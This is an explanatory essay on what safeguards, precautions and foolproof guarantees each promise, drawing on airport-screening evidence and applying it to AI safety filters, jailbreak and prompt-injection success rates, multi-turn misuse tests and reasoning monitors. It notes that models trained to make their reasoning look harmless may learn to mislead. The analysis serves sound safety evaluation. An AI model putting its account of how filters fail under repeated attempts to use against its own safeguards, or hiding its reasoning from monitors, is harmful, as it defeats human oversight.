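# Safeguards, precautions and foolproof systems in AI safety

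## What safeguards, precautions and foolproof systems each promise

A safeguard lowers the probability or severity of a harm without ruling it out. A precaution is a measure people take before the evidence settles whether a danger is real or how large it is. A foolproof system cannot fail in a stated way, whatever its users do. These definitions draw on safety engineering and the theory of risk and are not an official taxonomy of AI safety. Anyone judging a protective measure, such as a filter on a language model, needs to know what its makers promise before asking whether they have kept that promise.

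A safeguard can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. The value of an airport screener depends on how many knives would get aboard with nobody at the machine, and a single missed knife is almost no evidence about that number. People who blur the differences between safeguards, precautions and foolproof systems sometimes overlook this, and decide that a safeguard is useless because a screener missed a knife or a user coaxed a chatbot into an answer it should have refused.

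The opposite error is to assume that a system is safe because it has a safeguard. *Safe Design*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), uses the Titanic as an example. The ship had a double-bottomed hull with sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could fill with water without danger. People therefore believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. It sank in April 1912, and 1,500 people died. The compartments were a good safeguard, but so many people died because the compartments were treated as a guarantee and too few lifeboats were provided.

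### Hazard, risk and the word "safe"

Much of the vocabulary of safety comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which was written for people who draft technical standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

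The probability of harm depends on several factors. In a steam boiler, the hazard is the steam under pressure. How likely it is to scald someone depends on how often people stand near the boiler, how likely the boiler is to burst, and whether people can get out of the way if it does. Safeguards can act on any of these factors. A fence reduces exposure, a safety valve makes a burst less likely, and an alarm helps people escape. Another safeguard, running the boiler at lower pressure, can also reduce the severity of the harm.

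Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have put the measures in place. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a product can be safe in this sense and still hurt somebody. Two people can also agree on every estimate of a product's risk and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

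ISO/IEC write that "safe" can mean at most protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", though the public often takes it to mean protection from all hazards. They advise dropping "safe" and "safety" as adjectives wherever they add no information, and naming the objective instead. A safety helmet becomes a protective helmet, and a safe floor-covering becomes a slip-resistant one. The same habit would help with AI. A "safety filter" could be called a "filter against requests for help with biological weapons", which names the harm it is meant to prevent, so a buyer can ask how well it works.

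AI researchers use "safety" in much the same relative sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines the safety of an AI system as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. It defines a safeguard as a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Because this definition depends on what a measure is intended to do, calling something a safeguard in this sense is no evidence that it works.

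In *Safety Engineering*, an encyclopedia entry, Hansson names the two senses absolute safety, which is certainty that no harm will occur, and relative safety, which means that harm is unlikely but possible. Engineers can achieve only relative safety, but they approach absolute safety as an ideal. Hansson thinks both concepts are useful and blames confusion between them for many misunderstandings between experts and the public. For example, when an engineer calls an aircraft safe, meaning that its accident rate is very low, a passenger may well hear a promise that it won't crash.

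Hansson also contrasts risk with uncertainty. In decision theory, a choice is "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as in roulette, and "under uncertainty" when the chooser doesn't know them or knows them too imprecisely, as in choosing between two dinner parties. "Risk" in this usage describes the state of somebody's knowledge, while in Guide 51 it describes the harm itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of the word, including these two, and notes that almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty. Even a failure rate from long experience may be slightly wrong or may not carry over to a new setting, so anyone who treats the probabilities as known is choosing to simplify the problem.

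Some of the best protective measures guard against risks that nobody can quantify. A bridge designer who uses a safety factor of two makes the bridge strong enough to bear twice the greatest load it is expected to carry. Part of that margin covers unusually heavy loads and poor steel, for which engineers may have statistics. The rest covers mistakes in the theory, unforeseen kinds of failure, and human error in the design. The margin is a safeguard against these too, though nobody could say by how many percentage points it reduces the probability of collapse.

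### What each promise amounts to

The promise of a safeguard is that it makes a harm less likely or less severe than it would otherwise be. This can be true even when the remaining risk is large, and a failure does not refute it. To refute it, one would need evidence that the harm is just as frequent and just as severe with the safeguard as without it.

That can happen even when the device works. Hansson mentions drivers who, given better brakes, drove faster or braked later, and so lost some of the added protection. ISO/IEC also warn standard-writers against a measure that reduces one risk but creates another, intolerable one. A fair comparison is between the whole situation with the measure and the whole situation without it, including what people do differently once they know it is there.

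Whether an action counts as a precaution depends on when someone took it and on what evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes precautionary action as action before scientific certainty. The philosopher Per Sandin proposes that an action is precautionary if it meets three conditions: intentionality, uncertainty and reasonableness. He adds that an action is always precautionary with respect to something, and that people should state what. For example, a ban on a flame retardant may be a precaution against one illness but have no bearing on another.

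A precaution requires some evidence of danger, but not proof. Suppose toxicologists test a new substance and get results that are inconclusive but give real grounds for suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that scientists have good reason to keep such a suspicion out of the textbooks, because their standards of proof exist chiefly to stop them from announcing effects that aren't there. A regulator deciding whether to let people drink the substance has to weigh the possible errors differently, and can reasonably act on the same data. If the substance later turns out to be harmless, that alone doesn't show the precaution was a mistake. A critic would have to argue that the grounds were too weak at the time or the burden too great, and the dispute over the precautionary principle is largely about where to set those limits.

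Calling a system foolproof makes a much stronger claim, that a failure F has zero probability as long as the assumptions A hold, or P(F | A) = 0. A single counterexample within the assumptions disproves it. Such claims are possible in ordinary engineering when the failure is narrow enough. If a factory replaces a flammable solvent with one that cannot burn, even a careless worker cannot start a solvent fire. This is why engineers rank removing a hazard above guarding against it. The claim is consistent with ISO/IEC's statement that all products keep some residual risk, because the new solvent may still be poisonous and something else in the building may still burn.

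The guarantee depends on its assumptions. If the failure F cannot happen while the assumptions A hold, then P(F) is at most P(not A). An engineer who is 99 per cent sure of the assumptions has therefore shown that the failure has at most a 1 per cent chance, which may be an excellent result but does not rule the failure out.

Hansson illustrates this gap with a thought experiment. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Risk analysts calculate that the probability of sinking is extremely low and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson argues that the naval engineer should include lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the outcome may be disastrous. This is a strong argument against treating a calculation as a certainty, but a weaker guide to how much protection to buy, since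 any calculation may be wrong and another barrier can always be added. Hansson leaves the amount of protection to the engineer's judgment.

One measure can be both a safeguard and a precaution, because a safeguard is defined by its effect and a precaution by its timing and the evidence available. A foolproof system can also be a precaution if someone builds it before the danger is established. The definitions only exclude a measure that is both a safeguard and foolproof against the same failure, because a safeguard reduces the probability of a failure without eliminating it. A measure can still be foolproof against one failure and a safeguard against another. The new solvent, for example, rules out solvent fires and makes a fire in the building less likely.

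Both errors come from mistaking a safeguard for a guarantee. Someone who dismisses the screener over one missed knife is rejecting a safeguard because it can fail, while the people who thought the Titanic was unsinkable assumed its safeguards couldn't.

### Mistakes and attackers

"Foolproof" originally meant proof against a fool, someone who means no harm but makes mistakes. Guide 51 covers many of the same cases under the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children, the elderly and people with disabilities. ISO/IEC expect designers to allow for such misuse.

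Protection against accidents does not automatically protect against deliberate attacks. A guard that stops a hand from slipping into a machine, for example, may do nothing to stop someone from unscrewing the guard. Hansson asks of any claim to safety, "safe against what?", and uses bridges to show how much the question covers. Everyone holds the designer responsible if a bridge collapses under traffic. But people also climb the arches, dive from the railings, drop things on ships below and commit crimes in the dark corners. Hansson asks whether the designer must also protect against criminals or terrorists, but does not settle the question.

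Mistakes and attacks differ partly in their probability. Designers can often estimate how frequently mistakes happen, and a rare mistake stays rare because nobody is trying to make it. An attacker looks for the rare case and repeats it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. The figure comes from developers' own reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7 per cent chance. That failure rate might be bearable if users only encountered it by accident, but it gives poor protection against an attacker who has a few hours to keep trying and learns from each refusal.

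AI researchers use separate terms for the two. In the 2026 report's glossary, an AI system is reliable if it consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for, and robust if it behaves safely across a wide range of circumstances, including when people deliberately try to make it act harmfully. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a model is reliable but little evidence that it is robust, and a claim that the model is foolproof is incomplete unless the developer says which kind of person it is proof against.

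### One filter, three claims

In May 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic put a filter around its language model Claude Opus 4 to block dangerous requests. Its own report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains how and why. The filter consists of other language models that read the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at launch only about biological weapons. To build it, Anthropic's staff described which uses were prohibited, which were clearly fine, and which were potentially acceptable but close to dangerous. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained the filter to tell them apart.

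As a safeguard, the filter comes with a modest claim. Anthropic's main aim was to make it much harder to find a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably gets past both the model and the filter. The company concedes that "no classifier is perfect", and outside testers, whom it paid for such discoveries, had helped find a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. That is consistent with the aim. So is a user extracting the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, because the filter was never meant to withhold single facts that are commonly available. Anthropic was concerned about long projects that need repeated help, and a filter that interrupts those can reduce the danger even if it sometimes fails. Anthropic's tests provide evidence of how hard the filter is to break, but they don't measure how many attempts to make a weapon it would prevent.

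The same filter was also a precaution, because Anthropic switched it on before establishing that Claude Opus 4 needed it. Anthropic had decided to require stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, some outside testers reported that it behaved unlike anything they had examined before, and the company could not rule out the danger. Anthropic said that it might switch the filter off again if the model turned out to fall below the threshold. This meets Sandin's conditions for a precaution, since Anthropic acted on purpose, with reasons, and without knowing whether the model crossed the threshold. If it had waited for proof before installing the same software, the filter would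 still have been a safeguard but not a precaution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps with new models that year, as Bengio and colleagues record in the 2025 update.

A foolproof filter would never let a dangerous answer through. Anthropic does not claim this of its filter, and a single working jailbreak would refute such a claim. The claim is also hard to state precisely, because it needs a definition of "dangerous answer" that holds for every possible wording and covers answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. A filter that blocked everything would meet the guarantee, but nobody would pay for the model. The guarantee also assumes that every request passes through the filter. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from parts of it, and anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the filter. Anthropic's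 safeguard against theft is not foolproof either, since its standard calls for strong protection of the weights against most attackers, not all.

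## What airport screening achieves despite its misses

Airport screeners do badly in tests, but hijackings of American aircraft fell sharply when universal screening began. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes counted 124 hijackings of US airliners, including failed attempts, from 1968 to 1972. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and carry-on bags for weapons, and there was one hijacking that year.

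The two findings are about forty years apart. The metal detectors of 1973 were used mostly to find guns, while some of the testers in 2015 carried fake bombs, so screeners could have been good at finding guns but bad at finding bombs. Someone who reads only the 2015 result could easily conclude that screening does nothing. Whether that is right depends on what the tests measured and how much of the fall in hijackings was due to screening.

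### What the covert tests found

The 2015 figure came from officials who knew the findings of the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs the checkpoints. In one test the metal detector went off, but the screener who then patted the investigator down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the tests covered eight airports and that the investigators blamed technology, procedures and human error. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the results hadn't surprised the TSA. Its own tests had gone much the same way, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

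In 2017 the inspector general's staff ran undercover tests of airport screening again. For *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source who knew the classified report whether the failure rate was 80 per cent. The source replied, "You are in the ballpark," and called this an improvement on 2015.

Later results remain classified. *Aviation Security*, the public version of a January 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, omits the results of the TSA's covert tests. The inspector general finished another round in November 2025, but no failure rate from it is public. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it, none of them from the TSA's leadership.

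Some of what the investigators found has come out anyway. They reportedly found that certain body scanners "can't scan shoes", a phrase quoted by Senator Tammy Duckworth's office in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, allowed passengers to keep their shoes on at checkpoints in July 2025. The department said at the time that better technology and its other layers of security would make up for the change (WTOP News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy*, 2026). Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, was still defending the policy in November 2026, when he told a House hearing that the agency had never put travellers at risk (Price, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*, 2026).

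If the report about the scanners is right, an average detection rate could be misleading. A scanner might find most guns under jackets and almost nothing in shoes, and an attacker who knew this would hide a weapon in a shoe. Officials therefore have a reason to keep the details of a weakness secret, but then the public can't check whether anyone has fixed it.

### Why the testers' success rate is not the attackers'

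The detection rate is the share of real threats that a detector catches, but the people in these tests were not real attackers. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress that the agency's undercover testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly what its protocols were and could conceal items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could. Pistole had an obvious interest in saying so, and he was talking about earlier tests, but his argument is sound within limits. When testers target known weaknesses, their success rate shows how bad those weaknesses are, not how often an ordinary person with a pistol in a bag would get through.

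Screeners could fail far more often in tests by experts than against actual attackers. In an invented example, screeners catch 90 per cent of weapons carried in the usual ways but only 5 per cent of those hidden by an expert. They would fail 95 per cent of the time in tests by experts. If only one attacker in twenty had that expertise, they would still catch about 86 per cent of all attackers.

This explanation fits the 2017 tests less well. The investigators that year used secretaries and administrative workers instead of security experts, according to the source in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. Someone with inside knowledge may still have chosen the items and hiding places, so that untrained people were carrying out an expert's plan. But if the secretaries also did the planning, ordinary attackers might do about as well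 as they did. The full title of GAO's report calls for more "risk-informed" tests, and tests of the most likely and most harmful attacks would be much better evidence about the threat screeners face.

Even perfectly realistic tests would leave out people who decide not to bring a weapon because of the checkpoint. One has to look at the number of attacks to find out whether there are many such people.

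### Landes's estimate of the hijackings deterred

Landes modeled hijackers the way economists model other criminals. In his model, a potential hijacker weighs the gains from a hijacking against the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence. If the model is right, hijackings should become rarer when any of those three rises, and the broad pattern in his data fits this.

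| Period | US hijackings, including attempts | Share of hijackers caught within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 80% in 1961–1965 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 15% in 1968, rising to 60% in 1972 |
| 1973–September 1976 | 11 | 100% |

Landes used quarterly figures because annual ones would have given him only sixteen data points. About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no capture rate, so he filled those gaps with predictions from a separate regression. He also analysed the number of days, or of flights, between hijackings. With both methods, hijackings became significantly rarer as capture, prison and long sentences became more likely.

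Landes then fitted the model only to pre-1973 data and used it to forecast how many hijackings would have occurred without universal screening if the capture rate had stayed at its 1972 level. The model predicted 41 to 60 hijackings on top of the 11 that took place by September 1976. (Landes's conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but his detailed results and cost estimates use 60.) The forecast assumes a 1972 capture rate of 81 per cent, although he elsewhere gives 60 per cent for that year. A lower rate would have raised the forecast, so this choice probably doesn't exaggerate the number deterred.

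Landes attributes about 55 per cent of the reduction to the risk of being caught before boarding, and the rest to a greater chance of capture once a hijacking was under way. Screening could help there too, because a crew has less reason to believe a passenger who claims to have a gun if he has just walked through a metal detector.

Some of the first group may not have been deterred. The official records generally leave out people whom guards stopped before the gate, so a man caught trying to bring a gun aboard would be missing from the hijacking figures, just like a man who stayed at home. Screening succeeded in both cases, but it deterred only the man who stayed at home.

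American airlines and airports spent about $72 million on screening in 1974. Landes assumed the same real spending in the other years, added the cost of the government's equipment and subtracted what the government saved on air marshals and other security staff. This gave a net cost of $194 million up to September 1976, in 1974 dollars. If screening caused the whole reduction in hijackings, it cost $3.24 to $4.74 million for each hijacking deterred. If the 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba caused all of the increase in the chance of capture after boarding, screening cost $4.74 to $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred.

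Landes called these costs "enormous", and they exclude the time passengers spent in queues. They come to about 26 cents per passenger, which he calculated would be a fair price if being hijacked did the average victim between $76,718 and $219,221 worth of harm. Many hijackers of that period wanted to be flown to Cuba, but a hijacking that killed everyone on board would justify spending far more.

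### Whether screening caused the fall

The main weakness of Landes's forecast is that it can attribute to screening the effects of other changes at the start of 1973. In February of that year, the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. This made Cuba a much worse destination, but hijackers were already losing interest in it. The share trying to get there fell from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972, partly because news of how Cuba treated hijackers had reached the United States. If the share had stayed at its 1972 level, the agreement could have affected only about a quarter of later hijackers.

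Hijacking may also have been a fad that was ending anyway. Landes objected that a fad explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the number of hijackings. He used foreign hijackings as a separate measure, reasoning that a worldwide fad would rise and fall everywhere. Adding them to the model hardly changed the effect of the capture rate. He estimated that halving the fad between 1968 and 1972 would have prevented 19 to 23 American hijackings, while raising the capture rate from its average of 45 per cent to 80 per cent would have prevented 68 to 78. He also found that American capture rates and sentences did not predict hijackings abroad, which they might have done if the whole relationship were a coincidence of timing.

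A cruder calculation from Landes's figures also suggests that screening prevented many hijackings. Foreign hijackings fell from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 afterwards. If American hijackings had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about 40 instead of 11. The difference of about 29 is smaller than Landes's estimate but still large. It may understate the effect of screening, because other countries were installing metal detectors during those years and some of the foreign decline may also be due to screening.

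The criminologists Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined the question with more data and a different method. They collected records of 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003, and used 826 of them, from 1947 to 1985, for their main analysis. They measured the days from each attempt to the next, then used survival analysis, a method from studies of how long patients live, to estimate how much each policy changed the rate of new attempts, accounting for the year and recent successful hijackings.

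Dugan and colleagues' coefficients imply that the rate of new hijacking attempts fell by about 80 per cent for flights from the United States, and by about half for flights from elsewhere, after the policies of early 1973 took effect. The effect was no longer significant when they replaced February 1973 with later dates. This counts against the theory that hijacking was a slowly fading fad, since a gradual decline should have shown up at some of the later dates too.

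Their analysis cannot separate the effect of the metal detectors introduced in January 1973 from the effects of two measures that followed within about a month, the agreement with Cuba and a rule that put police officers at every passenger checkpoint. The police can reasonably count as part of screening, because detecting a gun is of limited use if nobody is there to arrest its owner. The Cuban agreement is a credible alternative explanation, but it cannot easily explain a fall in hijackings by people who had no interest in Cuba. An earlier Cuban measure does seem to have worked, since the rate of hijacking attempts to reach the island fell by about a third after Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970.

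The fad theory and the screening theory may also be compatible. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came faster after a cluster of successful hijackings, but not after a cluster of attempts in general. They cite Robert Holden's estimate that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, compared with two further attempts for each successful hijacking for ransom. Failed hijackings had no such effect. The probability that a hijacking from an American airport succeeded fell from 30 to 5 per cent after the 1973 policies. If hijackers were copying successes, screening may have helped to end the fad by reducing the number of successes they could copy.

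Some of the decline in hijackings would probably have happened without screening. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000. Seventeen people tried to do the same and failed, and Landes thinks the poor odds had deterred anyone else by the end of 1972. Hijackings also continued after screening began. Dugan and colleagues count 20 from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, although none from 1992 to 1999.

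An earlier attempt at screening had less effect. *Task force deterrence of air piracy* (Reighard and Dailey, 1978) describes a system, developed by a government task force, that combined a metal detector with a behavioural profile of the typical hijacker. In January 1972 the Federal Aviation Administration told airlines to screen everyone more tightly using one or more of several methods, including the profile, the detector and identity checks. Dugan and colleagues found no resulting fall in American hijackings. They suggest that hijackers were less likely to notice these measures than a metal detector at every gate. The earlier screening may also have been worse.

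Screening probably caused much of the fall in hijackings in 1973. Two studies using different methods found a sharp change when screening began, and the main rival explanations account for only part of it. The estimate of 41 to 60 hijackings prevented is much less certain, because it comes from a model of a few years of unusual behaviour.

### Terrorists and displacement

The evidence that the 1973 policies reduced hijackings is weakest for terrorists, the attackers people now fear most. Dugan and colleagues found that the policies significantly reduced only hijackings without a terrorist motive. They conclude that the policies had no impact on terrorist hijackings, which is a firmer conclusion than their data support. The estimated reduction was about 47 per cent for terrorist hijackings and 63 per cent for the rest. With only 123 terrorist cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything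 from a fall of about three-quarters to a small rise. The researchers also note that the difference between the two groups is statistically weak.

Even where screening prevents hijackings, some attackers may shift to a less guarded target, which is called displacement. Hijackings at foreign airports fell after 1973, though they should have risen if American screening had driven large numbers of hijackers there.

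A shift to other kinds of attack is harder to rule out. Both studies count only hijackings, so a terrorist who bombed an airline office instead of hijacking a plane would look the same in their data as one who gave up terrorism. Hijackers who wanted to get to Havana seem less likely to have switched, because other attacks would not have got them there. A terrorist group that wants publicity or hostages has more alternatives. Screening may therefore have prevented fewer attacks overall than hijackings, and decisions about whether to pay for it should take that into account.

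### How a screener who often misses can still deter

Deterrence can work at surprisingly low detection rates. Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody detects the weapon and loses L if somebody does, and let d be the detection rate. The attacker expects to gain (1 − d)G and to lose dL, so the attack is a bad bet when

d > G / (G + L).

Dugan and colleagues use the same comparison, written here in terms of detection. If the loss is ten times the gain, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so a screener who missed nine weapons out of ten would still deter this attacker.

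The formula also gives how bad capture must be to deter someone at a given detection rate. In the 2015 tests screeners caught 3 items out of 70, or about 4 per cent. At that rate an attacker would stay away only if the loss from capture were more than 22 times the gain from success. At the 20 per cent that the 2017 source suggested, the loss would only have to be more than four times the gain. Convicted hijackers in 1972–1974 got sentences averaging almost 30 years, and from mid-1971 more than one offender in ten died in the attempt. For someone who mainly wanted a free flight to Cuba, the loss could easily have been more than 22 times the gain.

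The detection rate in this formula is the attacker's estimate, so a prominent metal detector can deter people even if it works poorly. A news report that screeners missed 95 per cent of test items might weaken deterrence even if the machines stayed the same.

The formula also assumes that attackers weigh their chances at all. Some hijackers were mentally ill, which might have made them harder to deter. Landes found that courts had sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973 and 2 of 12 afterwards. If screening had deterred only the sane, that share should have risen, but it fell. Twelve people is a very small sample, so this is only weak evidence that mentally ill hijackers responded to the risk as others did.

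Attackers who expect to die are harder to deter, because prison means little to them and they mainly lose the chance to carry out the attack if caught. If they value that loss at half of what they would gain by succeeding, the detection rate needed to deter them rises to 67 per cent. Screening can still stop them by finding their weapons, but its record against testers gives little reason to expect that it usually would.

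Where deterrence does work, it can matter much more than detection. Suppose 100 people would carry weapons aboard if there were no screening, and the checkpoint deters 90 of them. If screeners catch eight of the ten who still come, screening has stopped 98 people. If they catch only two, the failure rate among those ten is 80 per cent, but screening has still stopped 92 people, provided that the other 90 still stay away.

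### Why most alarms are false

Besides missing weapons, a detector can raise false alarms. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and when real threats are rare, even a low rate produces a very large number of false alarms. In another invented example, 10 of 10 million passengers are armed, and the checkpoint has an 80 per cent detection rate and a 2 per cent false alarm rate.

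| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 8 | 2 |
| Unarmed | about 200,000 | about 9.8 million |

An alarm is useful because it raises the probability that a passenger is armed from one in a million to about one in 25,000, but it is a very poor reason to arrest anyone. Someone has to check the flagged passengers again and will almost never find anything. This makes it easy to become careless, which may explain how a screener could pat down a man with a fake bomb on his back and let him through.

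Better detection would hardly help with this. Even if the machine caught all ten armed passengers, only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce false alarms to 10,000, but if operators did this by making the machine less sensitive, it would also miss more weapons.

Airlines could reduce false alarms by using their detectors only on passengers who matched the hijacker profile. But an attacker who found out what was in the profile could avoid matching it, for example by buying a return ticket instead of a one-way ticket. Although the airlines tried to keep the profile secret, Landes could still list some of its features from published sources: male, aged 15 to 55, with a one-way ticket bought in cash.

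### How far the comparison with AI holds

Evidence from airports can help us judge the filters that developers put on AI models. Tests by experts who know how a filter works may give a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would get past it. If dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that the filter blocks may be harmless, even if its false alarm rate is low. Developers who count only the attacks they see will miss the people who never tried because of the filter.

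However, there may be far fewer of those people than at an airport. A hijacker has to turn up in person at a checkpoint with a police officer nearby, and one failure can mean decades in prison. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon may lose only a few seconds when the filter refuses, and can try again at once with different wording. If the user is anonymous and can open a new account, L is close to zero and the detection rate needed for deterrence is close to 100 per cent. For example, if the loss is one-hundredth of the gain, the required rate is 99 per cent.

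Developers can make an attempt riskier for attackers by checking who their users are, closing accounts and reporting serious cases to the police. These measures work only if attackers believe someone can trace them. Someone who runs a copy of a model on their own computer has no account that the developer can close.

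## How to measure an AI safeguard that sometimes fails

AI developers can build protection into a model, put it around the model, or restrict who uses the model and for what. Each kind of safeguard fails differently, which affects what a test of it can show.

### The main kinds of AI safeguard

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, people rate its answers, and the developer adjusts it to give more of the answers they rate highly. Developers also collect prompts that get round the refusals and train the model to refuse those too, which is called adversarial training. Bengio and colleagues judge in their 2026 report that this makes models harder to misuse, but that attackers keep finding new ways to get past the safeguards. One project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Some developers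 also remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. This seems to work better for keeping out a whole field of knowledge than for preventing one narrow behaviour.

Developers can also put a filter around the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues call filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks still get past them.

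Monitoring can reveal problems that a single answer might not show. A developer can follow a user's requests over time and close the account if they point to a weapons project, but this is difficult if the user splits the project into innocent-looking questions. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is a good way to spot harmful plans unless the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, which may teach it to mislead.

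Developers can limit who uses a model and what the model can affect. They might reserve a risky feature for vetted customers, or run an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, inside a closed environment called a sandbox. Bengio and colleagues consider sandboxes effective, but an agent without internet access cannot do tasks that require it, such as booking a flight. Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of this control, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and the developers cannot recall the copies.

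The 2026 report concludes that these safeguards are useful but imperfect. Developers still cannot fully prevent models from doing well-known and plainly harmful things, such as explaining how to commit crimes. There is also little evidence about how well safeguards work in everyday use, so most of what we know comes from tests.

### Failure rate per attempt

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that get past the safeguard. If testers send 1,000 dangerous requests and the model helps with 20, the failure rate is 2 per cent.

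Many tests are too small to measure a low failure rate. *Enmo Safety* (2026), a study of an oversight system for language models, used 25 harmful tasks per model, so a single task moved the result by four percentage points. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, because a safeguard that fails 11 per cent of the time would still get through 25 independent tasks without a failure in about one test in twenty.

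The failure rate also doesn't show how much the safeguard contributed. A model that knows nothing about viruses will give little help with biological weapons, with or without a filter. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add their safeguards. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, similarly compares a system's ordinary safety score with its score under attack.

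A safeguard's test result depends on what the testers count as an attempt. Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests in a paper published on 13 November 2026. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user is planning a romance scam.

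Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. These conversations are closer to how people misuse chatbots, but the failure rate depends on their length. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of failing at each turn would fail 18 per cent of ten-turn conversations, so two developers can compare their results only if their test conversations were about equally long.

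Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) supports Anthropic's criticism with a test of 15 closed models. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over longer conversations between 8 and 88 per cent. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a buyer who chose the one that did best against single prompts might not get the one that best resists a persistent user. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result fits the reasoning in Anthropic's paper.

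Testers also have to decide which answers count as failures, and they often use another AI model to do this. Business Standard reports that Anthropic cautions that such a model may pass an answer because it includes a safety warning, even if it also includes harmful information. Anthropic recommends checking the model's ratings against those of human experts.

### What repetition does to a low failure rate

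As with prompt injection, an attacker's chances grow with every try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a safeguard fails on 0.1 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts and over 99 per cent after 5,000. A safeguard that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts may therefore stop almost every casual user but hardly anyone who can automate thousands of attempts.

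Real attempts are rarely independent, and attackers who learn from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. But the 0.1 per cent may also be an average over very different attackers. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works 1 per cent of the time, while the rest have no chance. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but after 1,000 attempts each, only about 10 per cent of the attackers will have succeeded. Testers can tell these cases apart if they report how many attackers eventually got through as well as the average over all attempts.

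The number of attempts allowed also affects the results of tests of what models can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research skills on which a model scored about 0.15 with one attempt at each task. When DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72.

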